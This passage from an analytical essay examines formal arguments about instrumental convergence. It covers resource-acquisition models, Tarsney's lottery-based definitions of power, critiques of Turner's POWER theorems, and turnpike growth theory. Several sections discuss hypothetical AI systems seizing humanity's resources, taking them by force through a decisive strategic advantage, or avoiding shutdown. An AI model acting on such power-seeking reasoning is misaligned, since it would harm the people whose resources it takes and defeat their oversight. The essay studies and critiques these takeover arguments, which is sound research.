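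They consider it implausible that Earth would fail this test. Each square metre of land receives around 10⁷ joules of sunlight per day, and the living matter on an average square metre contains around 10⁸ joules of chemical energy, about ten days' worth of sunlight. They add that humans have readily extracted a surplus from the biosphere. But their figures don't subtract the energy an AI system would use to collect this energy, transport it and overcome any resistance.

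Yudkowsky argues by analogy that even an AI system with abundant resources would need some reason to care about Earth in order to spare its sunlight. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so an AI system that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only that fraction of the light by leaving a gap for Earth. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Yudkowsky argues that Arnault won't give someone $77 just because he has so much more.

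Abundance can still matter in the multi-region model, depending on the agent's goals. If the agent in the Bit Universe started with enough energy to turn every 0 outside h into a 1, it would have no use for h. The condition U(p) > u in Theorem 2 would fail, and some optimal strategy would leave h alone. The same would be true of a real agent that could fully satisfy its goals with resources from elsewhere.

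Abundance could also help if the agent cared slightly about Earth. Theorem 3 does not guarantee that the agent will take anything unless the gain elsewhere exceeds its stake in the region. If additional energy is worth less to an agent that already has a lot, the gain from Earth's sunlight may be tiny, and even a slight concern for humans could outweigh it. But an agent that valued every unit of energy equally would gain as much from Earth's sunlight no matter how much energy it already had.

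### Trading or taking

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the same model to answer Hall, who suggested in *Beyond AI* (2007) that powerful AI systems would behave ethically in order to benefit from trade. They conclude that an agent will trade with humans only as long as it gains more from trading than from taking resources by force or other means. They think it is reasonable to assume that trade is the easiest way to get resources from humans, but only if the machine is not much more powerful than all of humanity.

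The theorems do not treat trade as a special case. In the model, buying from people in a region and robbing them are different actions that both return tokens. Buying grain is a non-null action, because the agent gets a token it did not put in. An agent that only ever traded with humans could therefore satisfy the conclusion of Theorem 2.

The prediction that a powerful agent will take resources instead of trading for them needs two more premises. One is that the agent has an effective way of taking resources that humans cannot prevent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares provide this by imagining that the agent has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, and could cover the land with robotic laboratories, harming the biosphere. The other is that taking resources serves the agent's goals better than trading, once all the downsides are counted. If both premises are true, the agent will take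 the resources, because it always chooses the best available plan.

AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* challenges the assumption that a strong party can always replace trade with theft. Trade can create value that theft can't, because a thief can take only what already exists. Ants, for example, could clean the insides of pipes and other places that people can't easily reach. In the multi-region model, an action representing trade could likewise return tokens that no act of force would yield.

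Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks when a powerful AI system that cares nothing for humans would hold back from taking everything. In the basic model, the system wants zinc that humans own. Stealing it yields more than buying it, so the system steals unless humans can credibly punish it. But if the two sides interact repeatedly, the system may do better by taxing humans, because people who have lost everything will produce less zinc in future.

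Suppose taking everything yields 10 units of zinc now and 2 in every later period, while a moderate tax yields 6 in every period. In Thompson's model, the system prefers the tax if it values zinc in the next period at least half as much as zinc now. The same reasoning applies if humans can move their production to a rival system that would take less. Even if the system can take zinc only once, humans could produce just enough for themselves and demand payment before making more.

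The multi-region model could represent such a tax by making people's willingness to work part of the region's state. Suppose there are ten periods, and the agent can use any zinc it gets. Taking everything at the start would yield 28 units in total, while taxing people nine times and then taking everything would yield 64. Unlike Thompson's repeated game, this example has a last period. The agent would protect people's productivity until that period, when it would no longer have a reason to.

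Thompson's argument depends on human labour remaining useful to the system and partly on comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at producing everything. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a country needs fewer hours than its neighbour to make both hot dogs and buns, but trade still saves it one hour in 26 and its neighbour five in 50. Yudkowsky points out that this calculation assumes both workforces will continue to exist. It doesn't show that a horse's work is worth more than its hay, or that people can produce more with their land and sunlight than an AI system could. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds that a party able to force others to work, or to take their resources, doesn't have to pay them.

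Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, proposes a way to measure how much bargaining power humans would have. The model divides a fixed amount of resources between humans and an AI system. Let θ be the fraction of its output that the system could still produce without human help, and γ the cost humans could impose on it if bargaining failed, as a fraction of its full output. Let xₕ be the share of resources humans need to be as well off as they were before AI. If the system doesn't care about humans, it will accept a deal that leaves them better off than before only if

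xₕ < 1 − θ + γ

For example, suppose the system could produce 90% of its output without humans, and humans need 20% of the resources. If humans could only withhold their help, the system would give up at most 10%, which isn't enough. If they could also reduce its output by 15%, a deal would be possible, though not guaranteed.

Mohseni's condition makes the premise about relative power more precise. Greater capability weakens the system's reason to cooperate if it makes the system less dependent on humans, or if the costs humans can impose become small relative to the system's output. Mohseni assumes that both will happen as capability grows. Greater capability alone does not remove the reason to cooperate, because it raises the system's output by the same proportion with and without human help.

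Mohseni also accepts that an AI system could leave humans no worse off if it could get everything it wanted without taking anything they have. Mohseni argues that this is unlikely because the system's goals would be insatiable, and supports part of this premise by citing Omohundro, Bostrom, and Turner and colleagues on instrumental convergence. Mohseni's model can therefore show what would follow if AI systems always had a use for more resources, but it provides no independent evidence that they would.

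## Resources as a wider range of achievable outcomes

The theorems of the multi-region model hold only in worlds made of separate regions, where an agent can store tokens without penalty. Tarsney does not assume this structure. He characterizes a position only by which final outcomes the agent could bring about from there, and with what probabilities. A resource is useful if it widens this range.

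### Positions and lotteries

Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a finite decision tree. At some points the agent chooses a branch, at others chance determines the branch with fixed probabilities, and every path ends in a final outcome. The set of possible outcomes is also finite and must contain at least three. A strategy specifies what the agent does at each choice and can include randomising. Each strategy produces a lottery, or probability distribution over final outcomes. L(t) is the set of lotteries the agent could produce starting from tree t.

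Each branch leads to a smaller tree with its own set of lotteries. An agent that maximises expected utility takes the branch whose set contains the lottery with the highest expected utility. Unlike the multi-region model, this model allows for chance and doesn't require the utility function to be a sum of separate terms.

With three outcomes, each lottery is a point in a triangle. At each corner one outcome is certain, and points near the middle spread the probability more evenly. The lotteries available from a position form a region with no dents or holes, because the agent can randomise between any two strategies.

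### Three strengths of convergence

Tarsney asks what an observer could predict about an agent while knowing nothing about its final goals. He represents this ignorance by a randomly generated utility function, whose probability distribution must meet three conditions. Rearranging the same utilities among the outcomes must not change their probability. Every region of possible utility functions, however small, must have positive probability. Complete indifference must have zero probability, since an agent with the same utility for every outcome would have no goals.

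Many distributions meet these conditions, and a convergence claim has to hold for all of them. Tarsney doesn't assume, for example, that the utilities of different outcomes are independent. If two options are equally good, the agent picks between them at random.

Suppose such an agent chooses between two positions, one of which ranks above the other in power. The ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one, and strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher one. The ranking is absolutely convergent if the agent chooses the higher position with probability 1.

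### One set inside another

Under Tarsney's simplest definition of power, position i gives at least as much power as position j if every lottery available from j is also available from i (L(j) ⊆ L(i)). It gives strictly more if L(i) also contains a lottery that is not in L(j).

By Proposition 1, having at least as much power in this sense is weakly convergent, and having strictly more is strictly but not absolutely convergent. The weak claim follows from the copying argument, since the agent can do anything in the larger set that it would have done in the smaller one.

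For the strict part, Tarsney takes a lottery that is in the larger set but not the smaller. Because the smaller set is convex, a straight line can separate it from the new lottery. Some utility function increases across this line toward the new lottery, so an agent with that function prefers the new lottery to everything in the smaller set.

Slightly different utility functions give the same preference. If the new lottery is better by δ, changing each outcome's utility by less than δ/2 can't reverse the order. A region of utility functions therefore favours the larger set, and this region has nonzero probability. All other agents are indifferent between the two positions and choose at random, so the larger set is the more likely choice.

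### Wider in every direction

Under a stricter definition, interiority, position i is more powerful than j only if L(j) lies in the interior of L(i). An agent at i can then take any lottery in L(j) and shift a little probability from any outcome to any other.

Proposition 2 states that power in this sense is absolutely convergent. Unless the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, it can improve on its favourite lottery in the smaller set by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The improved lottery is still in the larger set, so the agent strictly prefers the larger set.

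Tarsney suggests that an agent might gain this kind of power by acquiring more of an all-purpose resource, such as money, energy or compute, that raises its chances of success whatever its goal. But he warns that it takes "quite a bit of idealization" to assume that a resource helps with every end. An agent that cares only about whether a distant star has exploded gains nothing from money if money can't affect the star.

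The multi-region model cannot meet this stricter condition. The model is deterministic, so even an agent without resources can reach some final state with certainty. That state is a corner of the space of lotteries, and a corner can't be in the interior of any set. An agent that can already reach its favourite final state gains nothing from more tokens. Theorem 2 therefore has to assume that the additional tokens make a better result possible elsewhere.

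Tarsney applies the same definitions to other convergent means. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could roughly reproduce it by doing nothing. An agent that gains free information can still act as it would have without it.

### What money adds with three outcomes

Suppose there are three possible outcomes, A, B and C. Without money, the agent can give any one of them a probability of 0.5, which leaves 0.25 for each of the other two. With money, it can raise the probability of its chosen outcome to 0.8, which leaves 0.1 for each of the others.

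By randomising, the agent without money can produce any lottery that gives every outcome at least 0.25. With money, it can produce any lottery that gives every outcome at least 0.1. The smaller set is in the interior of the larger one, so Proposition 2 applies. The increase in expected utility is

0.45 × (utility of the best outcome − average utility of the three)

This is positive unless all three outcomes have the same utility. But the size of the gain depends on the agent's goals, and so does the price the agent would pay for it. Suppose that trying to get the money carries some risk of ending up with the agent's worst outcome for certain. The last column shows the risk at which the agent would be indifferent between trying and not trying:

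| Utilities of A, B and C | Expected utility without money | Expected utility with money | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 37.5% |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.625 | 0.85 | 26.5% |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 16.7% |

Tarsney considers this willingness to take risks one reason the propositions matter, even though their proofs are elementary and Gallow dismisses a similar definition of power because it makes the thesis too easy to establish. Every agent that isn't completely indifferent will accept some risk to reach a position that is more powerful in the sense of interiority, but some agents will accept no risk to reach one that is more powerful only in the sense of inclusion.

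### Money that helps with only two outcomes

Now suppose money can raise the probability of A or B to 0.8 but cannot raise the probability of C. The highest probability the agent can give C is still 0.5, with 0.25 each for A and B. The agent can do everything it could do before, so inclusion holds. Interiority fails because the best lottery for C is on the boundary of both sets.

An agent that likes A or B best still gains from the money. Some agents that like C best also gain, because they can use the money to pursue their second choice. Suppose an agent gives C a utility of 1, A a utility of 0.9 and B a utility of 0. Without money, its best option is to pursue C, for an expected utility of 0.725. With money, it can pursue A instead, for an expected utility of 0.82.

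If A were worth only 0.5 to this agent, pursuing C would give 0.625 with or without money, while spending the money on A would give 0.5. In general, if C has a utility of 1 and the worst outcome has a utility of 0, money is useless to the agent when its second choice is worth 8/11 (about 0.73) or less.

Tarsney's assumptions about the distribution of utilities are too general to determine how common such agents are. If the three utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, about 24% of agents gain nothing from the money. Half of these still take it because they break ties at random. The overall probability of taking the money is therefore about 88%, so convergence is strict but not absolute.

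### Containment without a count

Neither proposition depends on how many outcomes there are. If C were divided into a thousand more specific outcomes, an agent with money could still do everything it could do without money. No agent would prefer the smaller set, though the proportion of agents that strictly gain could change. This assumes that the finer outcomes aren't distinguished by the means used to reach them. Otherwise, an outcome defined partly by being reached without money might be unavailable to an agent that has money.

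The proofs also don't use the assumption that the distribution treats all outcomes alike. Proposition 1 requires only that every region of utility functions has some probability, and Proposition 2 requires only that agents aren't completely indifferent. The conclusion that the larger set is at least as good holds for each utility function separately, so it doesn't depend on which goals are more common.

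The result about added options in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* needs no count either. In symbols, if an agent's set of available policies expands from Π₁ to Π₂, and the old policies keep their values at no extra cost, then

sup V(π) over Π₂ ≥ sup V(π) over Π₁

Here V(π) is the expected value of following policy π, and "sup" means the highest attainable value, or the limit that attainable values approach if there is no highest one. The inequality holds for one fixed objective, so it doesn't show how many objectives would benefit from the new options. According to the paper, the inequality also doesn't show whether a trained system would use these options well.

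In this version, value can depend on the whole course of events as well as the final outcome. This makes the inequality more general, but the condition that old policies keep their values becomes harder to satisfy. Gallow points out that choosing among more options takes more deliberation, and that having more options than other people can cause resentment. If the agent cares about either effect, an old policy may be worth less once the new options exist.

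Ranking positions by inclusion avoids counting outcomes but leaves many positions unranked. In the earlier choice between one outcome on the left and two on the right, neither set contains the other, because they have no outcomes in common. Tarsney acknowledges that inclusion and interiority will rarely, if ever, rank the options that real agents face, since most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. He thinks the results can still be useful approximations, just as results about free information are useful even though information is almost never free.

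### Relabelling the outcomes

Tarsney ranks more positions by relabelling outcomes before comparing the sets. Under permuted inclusion, position i gives at least as much power as position j if L(i) contains L(j) after some relabelling. In the choice between left and right, swapping the left outcome with one on the right places the left set inside the right set, so going right gives more power.

By Proposition 3, this ranking is weakly convergent but not strictly or absolutely convergent. The proof now requires the distribution over utility functions to treat outcomes alike, so that relabelling outcomes leaves the probabilities unchanged. A random agent is then equally likely to prefer a set or its relabelled copy, and adding lotteries to the copy can't make it less attractive.

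But the additional lotteries may only benefit agents that would have chosen the larger set anyway. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Agents that prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 go up, and those with the opposite preference go down. Adding the second lottery makes going down better for agents that would already go down, but it doesn't change which way any agent goes, so the probability of going down remains one half.

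Permuted interiority requires the relabelled copy to be in the interior of the larger set. Under this condition, the ranking is strictly but not absolutely convergent (Proposition 4). Agents that are almost indifferent between the smaller set and its copy strictly prefer the larger set, because it offers something a little better than the copy. Some of these agents slightly prefer the smaller set to its copy, so more agents prefer the larger set than prefer the smaller one.

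Some agents still choose the smaller set. Suppose one position offers only one lottery, which gives A a probability of 0.6 and B and C 0.2 each. A second position offers every lottery that gives C at least 0.5 and A and B at least 0.1 each. Swapping the probabilities of A and C in the first position's lottery produces a lottery in the interior of the second position's set. But an agent that values only A chooses the first position, because the second can give A a probability of at most 0.4.

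Under the permuted definitions, the ranking again depends on how outcomes are listed. If we split the left outcome into four outcomes that the agent can choose among, the right set fits inside the left set after relabelling, and the ranking reverses. Turner and colleagues' theorems also rely on relabelling.

Thorstad exploits this feature with an example called Dreamland. He replaces the shutdown state in one of their environments with a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave, each representing something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem implies that entering it tends to be optimal. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between Dreamland's states, but then shutdown being a single state would no longer show much about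 whether agents would avoid it.

Inclusion without relabelling doesn't give this result. An agent in Dreamland can't reach any outcome outside it, so inclusion ranks Dreamland neither above nor below staying out.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about actual agents by rearranging their goals. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have ended up with these values swapped. Tarsney treats outcomes alike to represent an observer's ignorance about the agent's goals, and does not argue that the goals of actual AI systems will be distributed this way.

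### Why no complete ranking exists

Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still be even weakly convergent for all the distributions he allows. His proof compares a position that helps the agent avoid a bad outcome with one that helps it pursue a good one. There are three possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other two with probabilities of 0.5 each. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 0.6, leaving the other two with 0.2 each.

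Suppose the agent's best outcome is worth 1, its worst 0 and the third v. Ruling out the worst outcome gives an expected utility of 0.5 + 0.5v, and raising the probability of the best gives 0.6 + 0.2v. So the agent prefers to rule out the worst outcome if v is greater than 1/3, and to raise the probability of the best if v is less.

If nearly all agents are easy to please (v close to 1), nearly all choose the first position, and if nearly all are hard to please (v close to 0), nearly all choose the second. Both distributions can treat the three outcomes alike and give some probability to every region of utility functions. So whichever position a complete ranking places higher, some permitted distribution makes agents more likely to choose the other.

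A numerical measure doesn't solve this problem. Tarsney considers averaging, over every possible set of outcomes, the highest probability the agent could give that set. In the example, this average is 0.6875 for the position that rules out an outcome and 0.65 for the one that raises an outcome's probability, but a hard-to-please agent still chooses the second.

The POWER measure of Turner and colleagues gives every state a number relative to a particular distribution of reward functions. If that distribution places all the reward on being shut down, shutdown has the most power.

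The framework can't always rank one bundle of resources above another. If an agent can leave resources unused without penalty, ten units of energy and ten of compute are at least as good as five of each. But there may be no ranking between a bundle with ten of energy and five of compute and one with five of energy and ten of compute. Similarly, one bundle might protect an agent against any single disaster, while another makes its most ambitious project more likely to succeed. Which bundle most agents would choose depends on how their utilities are distributed.

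Acquiring a resource often means exchanging one bundle for another. In the example of the hill and the yard, the agent has to melt its only bell to make a drill. If it melts the bell at the first step, it can finish with two bells, but it can no longer finish with one bell and an untouched hill. If it waits, it can still finish with one bell and an untouched hill, but it no longer has time to make two bells. Neither set of final outcomes contains the other, so comparing them by inclusion gives no reason to get the drill, even though a free drill would never be a disadvantage.

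Tarsney argues that his results are more informative about agents that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can produce every possible lottery, so its options include those of every other position, and it could not do better in any of them. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because small differences in the available probabilities make only small differences to expected utility. Many agents might therefore make large sacrifices or take large risks to gain such power, unless they already expected to do very well without it.

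One person's absolute power doesn't necessarily leave others with less. In one of Tarsney's examples, several friends are ordering a pizza, and each would accept whatever toppings another suggested, so they all have absolute power over the order. Power becomes at least partly competitive when people want different things and won't defer to one another.

How much the theory predicts about AI systems therefore depends partly on the world they act in. Tarsney contrasts a system that has a good chance of achieving near-absolute power with one surrounded by others of comparable strength. In the second case, seeking power usually carries serious risks and rules out some attractive alternatives, such as a quiet life, so knowing that power is a convergent means may not help much to predict what the system will do.

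## Money and growth: economic models in which different goals share a path

Tarsney's definitions rank positions by what an agent could bring about from them, but they don't specify which real things improve a position. Economists have studied two candidates in detail. Money buys whatever is on sale, so people with very different wants can all use it. And in some models of economic growth, producers who want different goods at the end do best by running the same processes for almost all the time beforehand.

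### What a larger budget contains

General equilibrium theory studies how prices balance supply and demand in every market at once. Debreu (1975), in *Four Aspects of the Mathematical Theory of Economic Equilibrium*, describes a consumer who has wealth w and faces a list of prices p. The consumer can buy any bundle of goods x that satisfies

p · x ≤ w

Here p · x is the bundle's total cost, the sum of each quantity multiplied by its price. If wealth rises and prices stay the same, the consumer can still afford every bundle they could afford before. Suppose apples cost 2 and nails cost 1. A buyer with 10 can afford three apples and four nails. A buyer with 15 can afford either that bundle or one with seven apples and one nail, which costs more than the first buyer has.

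Like Tarsney's inclusion, this argument holds for each set of wants separately and doesn't depend on the number of bundles. It requires that the buyer be able to leave money unspent (free disposal), so the formula uses ≤ instead of =.

The argument also requires prices that don't depend on the buyer's wealth. If sellers charged 2 per nail to anyone known to have 15, the richer buyer could afford only seven nails, while the poorer one could still buy ten. And if everyone's money doubled along with every price, nobody could buy anything new. Debreu notes that multiplying wealth and all prices by the same number doesn't change what consumers do. More money therefore helps an agent only if its wealth rises relative to prices.

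### Where money stops helping

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) wrote that "money is power" in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, an earlier version of their paper on optimal policies. But money gives power only over things that somebody sells. *Incomplete Markets* (2023) notes that markets can be missing because of externalities (effects on people outside a transaction) and public goods (goods that many people use at once). For example, someone who wants a quieter street usually can't pay every passing driver to be quiet.

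Markets can also be missing between different circumstances, such as wet and dry years. Suppose one farmer will earn 100 in a wet year and 20 in a dry one, while another will earn 50 in either. If they can trade wet-year money for dry-year money in advance, one for one, the first farmer can have any combination that totals 120 or less. This includes every combination open to the second farmer, whose total can be at most 100. Without such a market, the first farmer is better off in a wet year and the second in a dry one, so neither farmer's options contain the other's.

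Geanakoplos, in *Kenneth Arrow's Contributions to General Equilibrium*, describes the move from a full set of markets to an incomplete one as a change from one budget constraint to several. With a full set of markets, wealth is a single quantity, and more of it is always at least as good. When some markets are missing, money in one circumstance is a different resource from money in another, and an agent with more of one may have less of the other.

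Finally, the agent must want something that money can buy, unlike Tarsney's agent that cares only about a distant star. Debreu excludes such agents by assuming that a consumer always prefers a bundle with more of every commodity.

### A growing economy

An agent can also invest its resources to produce more. Turner and colleagues compare instrumental convergence to turnpike theory, a branch of growth economics named after fast toll roads. On a long drive, joining the fast road early and leaving it late saves time, even if neither the starting point nor the destination is on it. In their own similar example, someone who has to reach a random point on Earth as quickly as possible would probably start by driving to the nearest airport.

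The classic turnpike theorems use a model that John von Neumann published in 1937. It has fixed lists of goods and processes. Each process uses certain quantities of goods at the start of a period and yields certain quantities at the end, and doubling its scale doubles both. Workers don't appear separately, because the model treats labour as the product of processes that use up food and other goods. The model has no resources in fixed supply, such as ore, that would limit growth.

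Von Neumann looked for the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow while keeping its goods in the same proportions. Let A be a table of the inputs that each process needs, B a table of its outputs, and x a list of how intensively each process runs. The economy can grow by a factor of α per period if

Bx ≥ αAx

This means that the output of every good is at least α times the input. Von Neumann showed that, under certain assumptions, there is a highest possible α and a matching list of prices. At these prices, no process has outputs worth more than α times its inputs.

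### Two goods and ten periods

Consider an economy with two goods and four processes, each of which takes one period:

- one unit of good 1 makes four units of good 2
- one unit of good 2 makes one unit of good 1
- good 1 grows by half on its own
- good 2 grows by half on its own

Two agents each start with one unit of good 1 and have ten periods. One wants as much of good 1 as possible at the end, and the other wants as much of good 2 as possible. Both can use this plan:

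| End of period | Agent that wants good 1 | Agent that wants good 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of good 2 | 4 of good 2 |
| 2 | 4 of good 1 | 4 of good 1 |
| 3 | 16 of good 2 | 16 of good 2 |
| 4 | 16 of good 1 | 16 of good 1 |
| 5 | 64 of good 2 | 64 of good 2 |
| 6 | 64 of good 1 | 64 of good 1 |
| 7 | 256 of good 2 | 256 of good 2 |
| 8 | 256 of good 1 | 256 of good 1 |
| 9 | 1,024 of good 2 | 1,024 of good 2 |
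| 10 | 1,024 of good 1 | 1,536 of good 2 |

Both agents make the same first nine moves, and neither can do better. Converting the stock back and forth quadruples it every two periods, while leaving it to grow multiplies it by only 2.25. If the first agent just let its good 1 grow, it would finish with about 58 units. If the second made good 2 in the first period and then let it grow, it would finish with about 154.

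The same nine moves suit any other goal that depends only on the final quantities of the two goods. By the end of period 9, the agent has 1,024 units of good 2. It can convert some of them into good 1, let the rest grow and discard whatever it doesn't want. This lets it reach any final stock that another plan could produce. For example, an agent that wants two units of good 2 for every unit of good 1 converts three-sevenths of its stock in the last period and finishes with about 439 units of good 1 and 878 of good 2.

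But not every agent has to make these moves. The agent that wants good 2 needs one period of growth, because an even number of conversions would bring it back to good 1. It gets 1,536 units whichever period it chooses for growth, so it could begin by letting good 1 grow. An agent that needs only 32 units of good 1 never has to convert, since growth alone gives it 58.

### Why the detours are few

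Prices explain why the agents convert their goods so often. Suppose a unit of good 1 is worth 2 and a unit of good 2 is worth 1. Converting either good into the other doubles its value. A unit of good 1, worth 2, becomes good 2 worth 4, and a unit of good 2, worth 1, becomes good 1 worth 2. Letting either good grow raises its value by only half.

The initial stock is worth 2, so ten conversions make it worth 2,048. Each period in which an agent lets its whole stock grow reduces the final value by a quarter. With one such period, the agent that wants good 2 finishes with a stock worth 1,536. With two, it could get at most 1,152, so it never lets its whole stock grow in more than one period. The same would be true with a hundred or a thousand periods.

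*Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal* (Radner 1973, first published in 1961) proves a general result of this kind for agents that care only about the final state. Under certain conditions, an optimal path stays close to von Neumann's path of balanced growth in all but a limited number of periods. This limit doesn't depend on the length of the path, so an agent with a long enough horizon spends nearly all its time close to the balanced path.

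The proof compares two plans over T periods. If the agent has some of every good, it can throw away the excess at the start and follow the balanced path from then on, for a final utility of at least cα^T, where c is a positive number. Now consider a plan whose proportions are far from those of the balanced path in k periods. In each of these periods, the value of the stock grows by at most δα, where δ is less than 1, so the final utility is at most Cδᵏα^T for some other constant C. The second plan can be optimal only if

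δᵏ ≥ c/C

Since T has cancelled out, the limit on k is the same for every horizon, but c and C depend on the agent's goal. Suppose an agent wants only pearls, and no process can make pearls from the goods on the fast path. Following that path then gives the agent nothing it wants, so c is zero and there is no limit on k. The usual assumptions avoid this by ensuring that the fastest-growing economy produces some of every good on the list.

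Radner names two conditions as the most restrictive. The first is that the agent's preferences over final stocks are homogeneous, meaning roughly that multiplying all quantities by the same factor also scales up the utility. This rules out the agent that needs only 32 units. The second is that no other direction of growth is as profitable as the balanced path at von Neumann's prices.

The two-good economy doesn't meet the second condition. Its balanced path has two units of good 2 for every unit of good 1, and both quantities double each period. But at prices of 2 and 1, the two conversions are equally profitable, so any mixture of the goods can grow just as fast in value. The agents in the example share the fastest processes, but they never reach the balanced proportions because they start with only good 1 and their whole stock switches back and forth between the two goods.

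### One path for many goals, or for many starting points

Turner and colleagues summarise turnpike theory as the finding that "certain paths of accumulation are more likely to be optimal", and refer readers to McKenzie's *Turnpike Theory* (1976). The comparison is apt in one respect, since both theories describe regularities in what optimal agents do. But Radner's theorem contains no probabilities. It applies to every agent that meets its conditions, without specifying how many agents meet them.

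Turnpike theorems also differ in which agents share a path. *Turnpike Theory, a Current Perspective* (Khan and Piazza, 2018) distinguishes the classical results about plans with an end date from McKenzie's broader programme, which includes plans that continue forever. In much of this later work, the agent gains utility in every period, and its utility function helps to determine which path it approaches. Agents with different starting stocks may therefore approach the same path if they have the same goal, but different paths if their goals differ.

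Suppose an agent in the two-good economy values the good 1 it holds at the end of every period, but each period counts only a quarter as much as the one before. Converting its stock would leave it with no good 1 for a period, and it is too impatient for this to be worthwhile. It therefore lets its good 1 grow throughout and never joins the path that the other two agents share. The results that best support instrumental convergence are thus the classical ones, in which agents with different goals care only about what they have at the end.

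Even in the classical results, the modeller has to specify a list of goods, a list of processes that turn some goods into others, and a set of agents whose goals concern the listed goods before the theorem applies. The model cannot represent the goal of an agent that wants, for sentimental reasons, to preserve the original unit of good 1. The first conversion would destroy the only thing this agent cared about, but the model would record only that the agent had swapped one unit of good 1 for four units of good 2.

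### What economists count as one commodity

*Commodities and prices*, a textbook chapter, compares a bundle of commodities to a shopping list and notes that the question of what the commodities are is deeper than it appears. In general equilibrium theory, Debreu defines a commodity as a good or service with specified physical characteristics, delivered at a specified date and place if a specified event occurs. Two identical apples are therefore different commodities if one is delivered today and the other next year.

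These distinctions allow one theory to cover different kinds of trade. Geanakoplos describes saving as exchanging an apple today for an apple in the future, with the ratio of their prices giving the rate of interest. International trade becomes the exchange of goods in different places. Geanakoplos thinks Kenneth Arrow's boldest step was to treat an apple in New York as a different commodity depending on how much snow is falling in Paris, which makes insurance another kind of purchase.

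Von Neumann's model classifies goods differently. It treats a new machine and an old one as different goods, because they may produce different amounts. But it has to treat this year's apples and next year's as the same good, because otherwise it would make no sense to say that the stock of apples had doubled or that the economy had kept its proportions. Neither convention is a mistake, since von Neumann's suits the study of growth and the other suits the study of trade.

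Whoever lists the commodities also has to decide when to stop adding distinctions. *Market equilibrium via classifications of commodities* (Urbinati and Li Calzi, 2022) quotes a criterion from Geanakoplos that the list is complete when further divisions could not allow anyone to be more satisfied. Apples need separate entries for size only if somebody cares about size, or about something that size affects. The complete list therefore depends on what people want. This is awkward for an argument that starts from resources to avoid specifying goals, because the list of resources already contains information about goals.

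### Coarser lists and the value of a budget

In practice, nobody trades anything close to the complete list. Ten kinds of good in five places, on twelve dates and in four possible circumstances, would require 2,400 markets, most with few buyers and sellers. Markets therefore group similar goods together. Urbinati and LiCalzi (2025), in *Market Allocations Under Conflation of Goods*, give the example of a village that grows many kinds of grape along a river but blends them into two wines, one from the lowlands and one from the hills.

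They show that the same wealth can be worth more or less depending on where the boundary between commodities lies. In one example, goods are arranged along a line from 0 to 1, and three people each own a third of everything. The first person wants only goods from the first third of the line. The other two want only goods from the rest of it, and prefer those between 1/3 and 1/2. If the market divides the line into two commodities at 1/2, the first person has to buy some unwanted goods along with the wanted ones, and the three people's utilities are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3. If the boundary is at 1/3 instead, the utilities are 1, 1/2 and 1/2. Everyone is better off, although the goods, the tastes, the shares of wealth and the relative prices of the two commodities are the same.

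The boundary can also affect who is richer. In another example, Urbinati and LiCalzi keep two commodities unchanged and move the boundary between two others. The price of the first unchanged commodity ranges from two-thirds to one and a half times the price of the second. Someone who owns a unit of the first can therefore be richer or poorer than someone who owns a unit of the second, depending on how the market classifies goods that neither owns.

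A finer list does not always help either. It would let a buyer choose more precisely if prices stayed the same, but prices can change when the list does. Urbinati and LiCalzi describe two groups, one of which buys all of a commodity while the other has no particular reason to compete for it. When the market splits this commodity into two parts, one of which the second group prefers, that group starts bidding for the part it prefers. The first group can then buy less with the same share of wealth, and the total utility of the two groups falls.

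The argument about budgets still holds, since it works for any list with fixed prices. The classification affects what a given budget can buy and how much that budget is worth to someone.

### Splitting and merging the two goods

A finer list of goods can leave the shared growth path almost unchanged. Suppose good 2 comes in red and blue, good 1 can make four units of either, and each colour has all the uses that good 2 had. An agent that wants red, one that wants blue and one that wants good 1 can still share their first eight moves. At the end of period 8, each agent has 256 units of good 1, and in two more periods it can finish with 1,536 units of either colour or 1,024 of good 1. With a thousand colours, the agents could still share eight moves.

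Adding colours can nevertheless prevent Radner's theorem from applying. An economy that met his second condition would no longer meet it if one of its goods were split into two interchangeable colours, because any mixture of the colours would grow equally fast. The economy would be physically the same but would no longer have a unique fastest path. Economists can repair this by allowing for several fastest paths. Panek proves that an optimal path that reaches such a "multilane" turnpike stays on it, except possibly in the last period.

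A distinction between goods disrupts the shared path much more when no process can convert one into the other. Suppose some agents want only units of good 1 that descend entirely from other units of good 1. No process can turn good 2 into good 1 of this kind, so an agent that wants it has to let its stock grow from the beginning, and finishes with about 58 units. Its first move differs from the other agents', even though the finer list adds only one good. Real buyers make similar distinctions when they pay more for wine from a particular region or for an animal with documented ancestry.

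Merging goods causes a different problem. If the modeller lumped goods 1 and 2 together, one unit of the combined good would sometimes make four units and sometimes only one. Someone who noticed only the first case might expect one unit to quadruple every period and become more than a million after ten. The list has to separate goods that behave differently in production, regardless of what agents want. Physical facts limit how coarse the list can be, but they don't settle how fine it should be, because that also depends on which differences agents care about.

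## What changes when outcomes or regions are described differently

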